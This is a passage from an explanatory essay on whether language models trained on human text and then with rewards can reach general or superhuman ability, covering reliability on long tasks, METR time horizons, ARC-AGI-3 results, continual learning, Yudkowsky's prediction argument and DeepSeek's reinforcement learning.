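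Shojaee and colleagues at Apple took these results as evidence that the models had not developed general problem-solving ability. Their most suggestive finding was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves. They think this is probably because large river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, the model's ability depended heavily on how often people had written about each puzzle.

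Alex Lawsen soon replied in a comment called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs of people can't all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The test still marked models wrong for not solving them. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would exceed the models' output limits. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks. These objections undermine the results for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain failures on a solvable 11-move crossing, or on a tower of eight disks, which needs 255 moves.

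Sinha and colleagues instead think the models fail the tower puzzle because they eventually make mistakes in carrying out the method, since a model that makes the first hundred moves correctly evidently has the method. This would explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, but not why models produced fewer tokens as the puzzles got harder. Training may have led them to avoid very long lists, or they may have failed to detect how much work the puzzle required. Token counts cannot show which explanation is right.

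Newer models can carry out much longer procedures. In the same paper, GPT-5 added up 2,176 dictionary entries in a single response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. The task is artificial, and a model could in principle do the additions in parallel, so it measures only part of what a long real project requires.

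Researchers at the technology firm Cognizant went much further by building error correction around the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks for one move at a time, in a fresh conversation, and samples answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. It discards answers with signs of confusion, such as incorrect formatting. If each sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

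$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If each sample is right 99 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, which gives about a 34 per cent chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99 per cent. Small models without long reasoning were enough. The method needs somebody to divide the task into steps, and voting does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. But it shows that a system whose components err 1 per cent of the time need not fail after a few hundred steps. Engineers have long built reliable computers and communication links from unreliable parts in the same way.

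### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, provides the best-known evidence on realistic work. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

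METR (2026) published figures in January that put GPT-4, from March 2023, at a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to models adapting to their mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* and LeCun's argument both leave out this ability to adapt. Unlike a model writing an essay in one go, an agent that runs its code and reads the error message has a chance to correct itself.

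METR warns against relying on the exact numbers. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says the margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction and is larger for recent models. It also says horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Those for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. None of these problems could account for the whole rise from minutes to many hours.

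A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours still fails half the time on tasks of that length. If it were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. LeCun's formula may therefore still describe fairly well how success falls as tasks get longer, but the error rate has fallen so quickly that the formula no longer supports his prediction.

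He has other reasons for wanting a different design. He would like a system to plan its answer in an abstract internal form, improving the plan until it scores well on a learned measure, before putting it into words. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that he left Meta and is pursuing related ideas at his company, AMI Labs. Such a design might be more efficient than writing out a long chain of thought, but that would not show that a chain of thought can't do the same work.

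### Skill that comes from practice

Chollet's argument would stand even if models never made mistakes. Because he equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skill, a high score on a task tells him little if people prepared the system for it. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

$$\frac{\text{difficulty of the generalisation}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

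A developer can raise a system's score at a game by having it practise for ten thousand rounds instead of ten, but the extra practice also increases the denominator. He concludes that adding data could make a system expert at one task after another without making it able to handle a task nobody had prepared for.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this with games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best score by a frontier model was 0.37 per cent in the ARC Prize Foundation's March 2026 paper and 0.50 per cent in the April revision. Scores then rose very quickly.

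| 2026 | Model and test set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| April revision | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. It passes on what the model would see, returns the model's moves and handles the record of what has happened so far. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the foundation treats the 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it while it works. The foundation published both scores on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so the difference comes from the set-up, not an improvement in the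 model.

It isn't clear which figure better represents Astra. A person playing an unfamiliar game can remember what happened earlier, so it seems fair to let a model use its own form of memory. But a test comparing models has to hold everything else constant. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Either score makes it hard to argue that language models trained on human text cannot learn an unfamiliar game. But neither score includes the bottom half of Chollet's fraction, because the test counts the moves a system makes in the games but not how many similar games it may have practised on beforehand. Chollet would discount much of Astra's score if it had learned from a huge number of similar games. Otherwise, its result is very direct evidence against his 2019 argument.

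An experiment with a simpler game found that models also differ from people in what they choose to learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compared five models with 175 people who had tried to discover the recipes for six potions over 144 rounds, choosing which potion to attempt. People explored the potions gradually, in ways that varied from person to person. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly. Repeating a solved recipe scores well during the game but leaves a player unprepared for the surprise test at the end, which covers every potion.

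This is weak evidence of an inability to learn. Nobody had told the players that a test was coming, so a model that kept making the potion it already knew may have been acting sensibly. The main comparison also used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and models that predate the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, though asking the models to reason helped only a little.

### How much data people and models need

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped to establish that larger neural networks work better. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and called this a very fundamental problem. He compared a model trained with rewards to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming. In his comparison, a second student who practises for 100 hours and also does well will probably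 have the better career, because that student's skill carries over to other work. He expects current methods to keep improving for some time and then to peter out.

Models need far more text than people do, which supports him. LeCun has estimated that a person would take 170,000 years to read a training set of 10 trillion tokens, and *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checks his figures, gives about 95,000 years of reading without a break. People become competent lawyers or programmers after reading a tiny fraction of that. *Transformer* makes a similar comparison for driving. The writer needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the writer would have covered 1,500 miles in practice, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 100,000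 times as far.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Waymo's mileage is what its fleet has driven so far, not the minimum its software needed to match a person, and that software isn't a language model. The learner had also spent years watching traffic, walking around objects and judging distances before driving. LeCun uses this earlier experience to argue that children receive more data than language models do. He estimates that the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, which over 16,000 waking hours gives about 10¹⁵ bytes by the age of four. According to the post, other estimates of the nerve's capacity are ten times lower, and the useful information is probably far less again, because what people see changes little from one moment to the next.

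Evolution might also have done some of the training in advance. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which were essential to survival for millions of years. He doesn't think it can explain why people learn mathematics and programming so reliably, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning. This is reasonable, but another possible explanation is that mathematics reuses abilities that evolved for space, quantity and language.

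Pretraining is also a poor comparison for a person learning a single new skill. Like an adult, a trained model can learn the rules of an invented game from a few pages of text, without any change to its parameters. ARC-AGI-3 compares people and models at this stage, after each has acquired general knowledge. Scores since March suggest that the difference between them at this stage has narrowed much more than the difference in the total data they learn from.

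Even a very inefficient learner can become better than people if it can practice enough. AlphaGo Zero surpassed people at Go by playing far more games than any professional could play in a lifetime. Poor sample efficiency is a much greater obstacle where experience is scarce or hard to get, as with a rare disease, a new kind of laboratory instrument or the unwritten customs of one workplace. Practice in subjects where answers can be checked automatically may make up for some of this scarcity, depending on how well what is learned transfers.

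### Learning that stops

People who learn the customs of a workplace still remember them days later. A language model can't learn from its work in this lasting way, because its parameters stay fixed once its developer releases it. Sutton finds this strange. He told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual" and that researchers should not need a special name for continual learning.

Developers cannot simply leave training switched on, because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters serve many purposes, as a network with only two of them can illustrate. Suppose it computes

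$$\text{answer}=ax+by$$

and has learned *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, so that it correctly answers 10 when *x* and *y* are both 1. Now train it on a new case, in which *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the right answer is 9. Only *a* affects this case, so training raises *a* to 9 and leaves *b* alone. The network gets the new case right but now answers 14 to the old one. Values that fit both cases do exist (*a* = 9 and *b* = 1), and training on the two together would find them. A network that sees only the new case has no reason to.

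Long training can cause a different problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Sutton and several colleagues trained a network to tell apart one pair of photograph categories after another. A standard network's accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent by the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the network's least-used units, so that it always has fresh ones to learn with.

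Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The published experiments provide much better evidence that the algorithm preserves a network's ability to learn than that it prevents forgetting, and they used networks far smaller than a modern language model. Sutton and Javed want to do more than repair existing models, but Oak Lab has not yet shown that an agent that learns continually can acquire anything like the breadth that pretraining provides.

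Developers of language models have found ways to do without continual learning for many purposes. The simplest is to leave everything relevant in the context. A model that has read a company's manual and the last month's messages can use them as if it had learned them. Long contexts used to make models less accurate, but Sinha and colleagues found that the largest models stayed nearly perfect through 100 turns of their dictionary task if the earlier answers were correct. But the context eventually fills up. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would fill a million-token context in under six hours.

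An agent can work for longer by writing notes, clearing its context and reading the notes when it needs them. This works well for facts, decisions and instructions that fit into words, but the agent has to realise at the time what will matter later. Managing the context well can make a great difference, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. It is less clear that notes can replace practice. A person who has read a page of advice about debugging a particular program is not as good at it as someone who has done it for a year, and a model that starts each day by reading the advice may stay closer to the first person.

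Retraining does change the parameters. A developer can collect records of what users and agents have done, mix them with older data so that the model doesn't forget what it learned before, and release an improved version some months later. This is equivalent to training on both cases together in the two-parameter example. Retraining lets a model learn new science and new programming languages, and learn from common mistakes. But it does little for a hospital or law firm that needs a model to learn its particular methods this week, and whose records may be too private to send to the developer.

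How much it matters that a model cannot store new long-term memories depends on the definition of general intelligence. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, such a model can score at most 90 per cent. A definition based on doing people's jobs has no separate memory requirement, so a model would meet it if notes, long contexts and frequent retraining let it do a year's work as well as an employee who remembers the year. METR's longest reliable measurements cover tasks of about two working days, which is too short to show whether models can do this.

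## The view that predicting human text can demand more than human ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, argues that predicting what someone will write can require an ability that the writer doesn't have. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) He is disputing a simpler argument for Silver and Sutton's view that imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence. According to that argument, people wrote the training text, so a model that learned to predict it perfectly would be only as capable as those people. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses predicting text with writing it.

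### Predicting a writer and being one

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. A writer can produce the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking the primes 89 and 97 and multiplying them once. A model given only "8,633 =" has to factor the number to predict what comes next. If it divided by each prime in turn, it would reach 89 on the 24th attempt.

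Pretraining would reward a model that could do this. Suppose each number is a single token. A model that can't factor, and treats all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely, has a loss of 3.04 when the writer's next token is 89. A model that can factor, and expects writers to put the smaller prime first nine times in ten, has a loss of 0.11. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage this for large primes. He argues that the training task keeps getting harder well beyond the ability of the people who produced the text.

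He makes a similar point about mistakes. A teacher who can predict that a particular pupil will add 1/2 and 1/3 and get 2/5 probably understands fractions better than the pupil does. If the teacher then plays the pupil in a sketch and gives the wrong answer, that doesn't make the teacher bad at fractions. Similarly, a model that reproduces human errors might still be able to get the right answer.

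Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who commented on the post, thought that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process behind it. A model could learn to add fractions as the pupil does, by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, without understanding why that is wrong. But it would also read other people's correct sums, and to predict those too, it would need to learn the right method and when to expect each method.

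Kulveit also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. He argued that the human brain makes predictions too, from its senses, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard. Physicists searching for new particles, for example, are trying to predict what their detectors will record. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* notes that Yudkowsky fell back on a weaker claim in the comments, that being a human isn't enough to do the model's task. The weaker claim is true, and it is all he needs to answer the argument that AI trained on human text can't surpass humans.

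### Text that records observations

Much of what people write reports results they didn't need to be able to predict, such as the temperature at which a compound melted or who won an election. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of medical notes. A doctor can record the result of a biopsy without having predicted it, but a model that has read only the earlier notes would predict the result better if it could diagnose the patient. The web also contains games between chess programs that are much stronger than any person, and predicting their moves well requires superhuman chess ability.

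*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s but never found the law that governs its movement. Johannes Kepler later used the records to work out that planets move in ellipses. If a model trained on text from before 1601 had to predict each new entry in Brahe's journal, its loss would fall if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, whether or not Brahe could.

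Ilya Sutskever put the argument more generally in March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that led to it, which for human writing includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that one could then ask a model that understood people this well what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate an answer from the people it has read about. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

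The pseudonymous writer Janus made a related argument in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. Janus argued that the most a model can learn from a set of records depends on what the records together imply about the world, not on how capable the best author was. Suppose one diarist writes that the noon ferry from the port reaches an island at two. In another diary, an islander who has never been to the port writes that the half-past-two bus from the island's harbour reaches a village at three. Neither writer knows how to get from the port to the village, but someone who read both diaries could work it out. Janus added that such knowledge may be hard to extract.

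The records still limit what a model can learn from them, because some facts leave no trace there, but this limit is much higher than the ability of any one author. A model trained on text from before 1601 could not have discovered Neptune, however good it was at prediction, because nobody had yet recorded anything that depended noticeably on the planet's existence.

### Doing the same thinking with fewer slips

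The online supplement also makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on unusually hard predictions. A model could learn people's general thinking skills, then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, considered how a game might continue, as its programmers did when they played, but far more quickly and accurately.

By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a mathematician who cuts their error rate to a tenth can complete arguments about ten times as long with the same methods. The supplement gives several reasons why a model might make fewer mistakes. For instance, further training might remove them, or the parts of the model that predict human mistakes might not be prone to those mistakes themselves.

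This would be enough to beat the best individual person on many tasks, but it's less obvious that it would produce new ideas. The supplement argues that insights are built from ordinary parts, so a student who has learned a teacher's techniques can recombine them. Its main evidence is AlphaGo, which did not learn by imitation alone. The supplement concedes that language models did not yet seem to have exceeded their teachers when the answer was drafted in early 2025, though a note adds that some had since begun to do new mathematical work.

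### People against models at predicting text

If predicting human text required only human ability, people should be good at it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested how well people do it with two online games. In the first game, 60 people read random passages from a collection of web pages and guessed the next token. After each guess, the website showed them the correct token and they guessed the one after it. They made 18,530 guesses in total.

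On average, the players were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest model in 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time on the same text. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, was more accurate than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

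Part of the difference arose because the text was split into tokens, which are unfamiliar to people. Counting only tokens that were whole words brought the players considerably closer to the models. But this also excluded many rare names, which models know better than people do, so it is unclear how much the tokens themselves mattered.

The first game also scored only people's top guess, whereas pretraining scores the probability given to the real next token. A fairer test would compare probabilities, but nobody can write one out for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so the second game showed 54 players a passage and two possible next tokens. One was real and the other came from a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The players chose from 11 probabilities to show how likely they thought each token was to be the real one. The researchers used 1,640 comparisons to estimate people's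 perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 12 means the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

People did worse than the small GPT-2 here too, but this result is weaker evidence. Some players found the scoring confusing, and the method penalises anyone who is bad at turning a hunch into a percentage.

The results make it very hard to argue that performance on the training task stops at the human level, because small models had passed that level by 2022. But they also pose a problem for Yudkowsky's side, because GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text and much worse than them at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to allow for every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one that makes sense. A model can predict text better than people by knowing how often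 a surname or phrase occurs, without reasoning any better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict well on average and still plan poorly, and that the models' score may partly reflect how much more they know than people do.

### Whether training finds the ability

A training objective can reward an ability that training never produces. Kulveit compares this to predicting winning lottery numbers, which people have a strong incentive to do but nobody learns to do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. If a trained player wins a third of its games, as it would by guessing, we can't infer anything about its intelligence from the difficulty of perfect play.

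Hard predictions also make up very little of the text. Suppose that one token in ten million is the first factor in a list like Yudkowsky's. Learning to factor would cut the loss on those tokens from 3.04 to 0.11, which would lower the average loss over all the text by about 0.0000003. If the model became slightly better at placing commas, cutting its loss by 0.001 on one token in 20, the average would fall by 0.00005, about 170 times as much. A large enough model might eventually learn both. But a method of factoring that is half right may not improve the predictions at all, so there may be no series of small improvements for training to follow.

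Brahe's journal has the same problem. Kepler rejected one of his early models of Mars's orbit because it missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the full moon's width. A predictor could use the wrong model and still get most of each entry right. The supplement itself mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

An experiment in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* shows that training can fail to teach even a simple ability. The researchers gave a model a map in which several paths led out from a central point, and trained it to write the path from the centre to a chosen endpoint. During training, the model predicted each token with the correct earlier tokens in front of it, so after the first step it could find each next point by following the same path on the map, without considering the endpoint. Only the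 first step required looking ahead, and the model never learned to choose it better than chance. It did learn the task when trained to write the path backwards from the endpoint, which requires no looking ahead. The researchers attribute the failure to supplying the correct earlier tokens during training, not to the design of the network.

Text can be much easier to predict when it includes the intermediate steps. If the writer of "8,633 = 89 × 97" had found the factors by trial and recorded every division, the model would only have to predict one short calculation at a time. The paper cites theoretical work in which models could learn some tasks only when the training text included the intermediate steps. But a model trained this way is learning a method that somebody has already written down, so the result is weaker support for the idea that learning to predict text makes models more capable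 than the people who wrote it.

The argument is more persuasive for broad abilities than for special feats. Following an argument, keeping track of quantities and working out what another person knows all help predict a large share of what people write. Training is much more likely to produce and improve these abilities than a way to factor large numbers, and nothing in the objective stops the improvement at the human level. Whether it stops there in practice depends on the data, the network and the amount of computation. By November 2025 Sutskever had become more doubtful about this. He still told Patel that text is the world as people project it onto the page, but he pointed out that the supply of text is finite and did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

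### Predicting well and acting well

Even if training produces a superhuman predictor, its output will still be a prediction of what people would have written. If the model has learned from Brahe's journal exactly how Mars moves, it will give the right position for tomorrow night, because that is what Brahe would record. But if someone asks it why Mars sometimes moves backwards, the most accurate prediction is the explanation an astronomer of 1601 would have given, which would not reflect what the model has learned about the orbit.

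This difficulty applies to Sutskever's imaginary person of great insight. Mathematicians have never accepted any of the many claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. A model that predicts text superbly would have learned this, so after the heading "A proof of the Riemann hypothesis" it should predict another mistaken proof. Specifying a brilliant author in the prompt may help, but much of the text presented as a brilliant author's work isn't. Janus makes a related distinction between a model and the characters it can produce. A better predictor can portray wiser characters, but it can also portray foolish ones more accurately, and the text it is given determines which it produces.

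Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that models trained this way could become much smarter than people in the limit, but wanted to know where their useful thinking would come from before then. Someone could ask a model to predict how a news story will end, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning through the question step by step. The model is benefiting from steps it learned to copy from people if the second method gives better forecasts, and has learned something about the world that people's written reasoning doesn't contain if the first does. Christiano thought each method would be better in some ways, but that copying human steps seemed most useful for most economically valuable work. The early success of chain-of-thought prompting fits this view, and suggests that much of what made those models useful was closer to human reasoning than Yudkowsky's argument implies.

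The right prompt can sometimes draw out more than a typical human answer. Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that some records give the result before its causes. If many chess records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can write that White wins and let the model continue. The model then has to predict moves that lead to a win, and Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level this way. A third commenter, titotal, replied that the model would still be matching patterns in human games, and that a program built to win would beat it easily.

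Training with rewards is a more direct way to draw abilities out. The reviewer who examined Yudkowsky's retreat in the comments called the question of what a model could do from predicting human text alone "academic in 2024", because developers were already training models in many other ways. The answer still matters because later training builds on what the model learned from prediction. If prediction has already given a model knowledge that its ordinary answers don't reveal, rewarding correct answers may bring it out fairly quickly, but later training would have to produce any ability that pretraining didn't.

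## The view that human records are a starting point and reward does the rest

The companies that build the leading models treat imitation as the first stage of training. A model trained to predict human text can sometimes solve a hard problem, and training it with rewards then makes it succeed more often.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek take this view in *DeepSeek-R1*, which explains how they trained their reasoning models. They write that their base model had read a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could find and strengthen the good ones. They argue that the developer then needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than many worked solutions written by people. Where a program can check the answers, they think machines trained this way are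 "poised to surpass human capabilities".

By 2026 this had become the industry's main bet. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the bet as training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied settings, hoping they will learn general skills such as how to make progress for weeks despite mistakes. Scale AI supplies training data to several laboratories. One of its executives said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, February 2026).

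People who do this work still disagree about how far it will go. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them what technical obstacle might leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but that weak judgement or an inability to check their own work might keep holding models back. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, wondered how far current training methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Schulman nevertheless thinks AI may need only three or four years to outdo the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer, according to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), a Chinese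 summary of the conversation.

### Attempt, check and reinforce

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, starts with a question whose answer can be checked. The model writes several attempts, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

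$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, and std(*r*) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

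The algorithm uses these numbers as weights when it adjusts the model's parameters θ. Leaving out some refinements, the change is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\ln \pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

where *G* is the number of attempts, $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to attempt $o_i$ at question *q*, and ∇ picks out the change in the parameters that would raise this probability fastest. Correct attempts become more probable and wrong ones less so. Pretraining uses the same kind of update, but on text that people wrote and with every weight equal to 1. Reward training therefore amounts to a model imitating its own successes and avoiding its own failures.

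The refinements keep the training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain from making an attempt more or less likely. Another penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps.

The size of the advantage depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
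|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success gets a large weight, so the model learns most from it. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

Starting from human text matters so much because a network that had read nothing would practically never produce a correct answer to reward. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6 per cent of its groups of 16 will contain a success, compared with only about one group in 62,500 if it solves the problem once in a million attempts.

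Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. Suppose a problem has three steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on one-step problems raises its accuracy to 50 per cent per step, it will solve the three-step problem one time in eight, often enough for the algorithm to learn from that problem directly.

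### An early version

This staged progress appeared in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), one of the first systems that trained a language model on its own successful reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They showed it a few worked examples, had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They trained the original model on what they had kept, used the result to attempt the questions again, and repeated the process. In the update above, correct attempts had a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0.

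The model was generally bad at adding numbers of a given length until it had become good at adding numbers one digit shorter. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its accuracy rose from 36.6 per cent to 68.8 per cent. The same model reached 60 per cent when trained to answer without reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues also found a way for the model to learn from problems it had failed. They gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning as if it had never seen the hint. This raised its score on the common-sense test to 72.5 per cent, close to the 73 per cent of a model 30 times as large that answered directly. It also raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent in a single round. With further training on longer sums, the model correctly added many nine- and ten-digit numbers, although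 it had never practised on numbers that long.

The hint helps only if somebody already knows the answer, so it can't produce the first solution to an unsolved problem. The method also needed a model that already did better than chance. It failed even on addition with GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested the approach on a much larger scale with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers usually train a base model on good worked examples before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected imitating human solutions would stop the model from exploring better methods. People's written solutions often leave out where the writer checked a step or changed course.

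The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion parameters and had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 from mathematics exams and competitions, 17,000 from programming competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran tests on its code. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but no reward depended on how it reasoned.

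Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

The researchers tracked the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, well above the average contestant's. When they took the most common of its 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent.

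The model also began to write much more before answering, checking its work, reconsidering earlier steps and trying other methods. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering. In one example, which the researchers call an "aha moment", the model stops partway through its algebra to go back over the problem. Its reinforcement learning included no demonstrations of this behaviour.

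But its pretraining data probably contained similar behaviour. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training data included a significant amount of written reasoning, and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Zichen Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), found "aha moments" in the base model's output before any reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in answer length to a bias in the algorithm that made wrong answers longer. So not all of the added length is evidence of better thinking, though this doesn't explain away the large rise in accuracy.

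Another experiment suggests that these habits affect how much a model gains from reward. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), used the same rewards to train two small models on a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Alibaba's Qwen model, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved far more than Meta's Llama model, which rarely did either. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples reached wrong answers. Whether reward can create an ability that the base model lacks altogether is a separate dispute.

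DeepSeek's next model, DeepSeek-R1, provides some evidence that making a model reason more like a person can make it perform worse. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore took some of its successful reasoning, had people and another model rewrite it in a more natural style, and trained the base model on a few thousand examples before applying reinforcement learning. At that stage the new model scored 59 per cent on the mathematics examination, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9 per cent.

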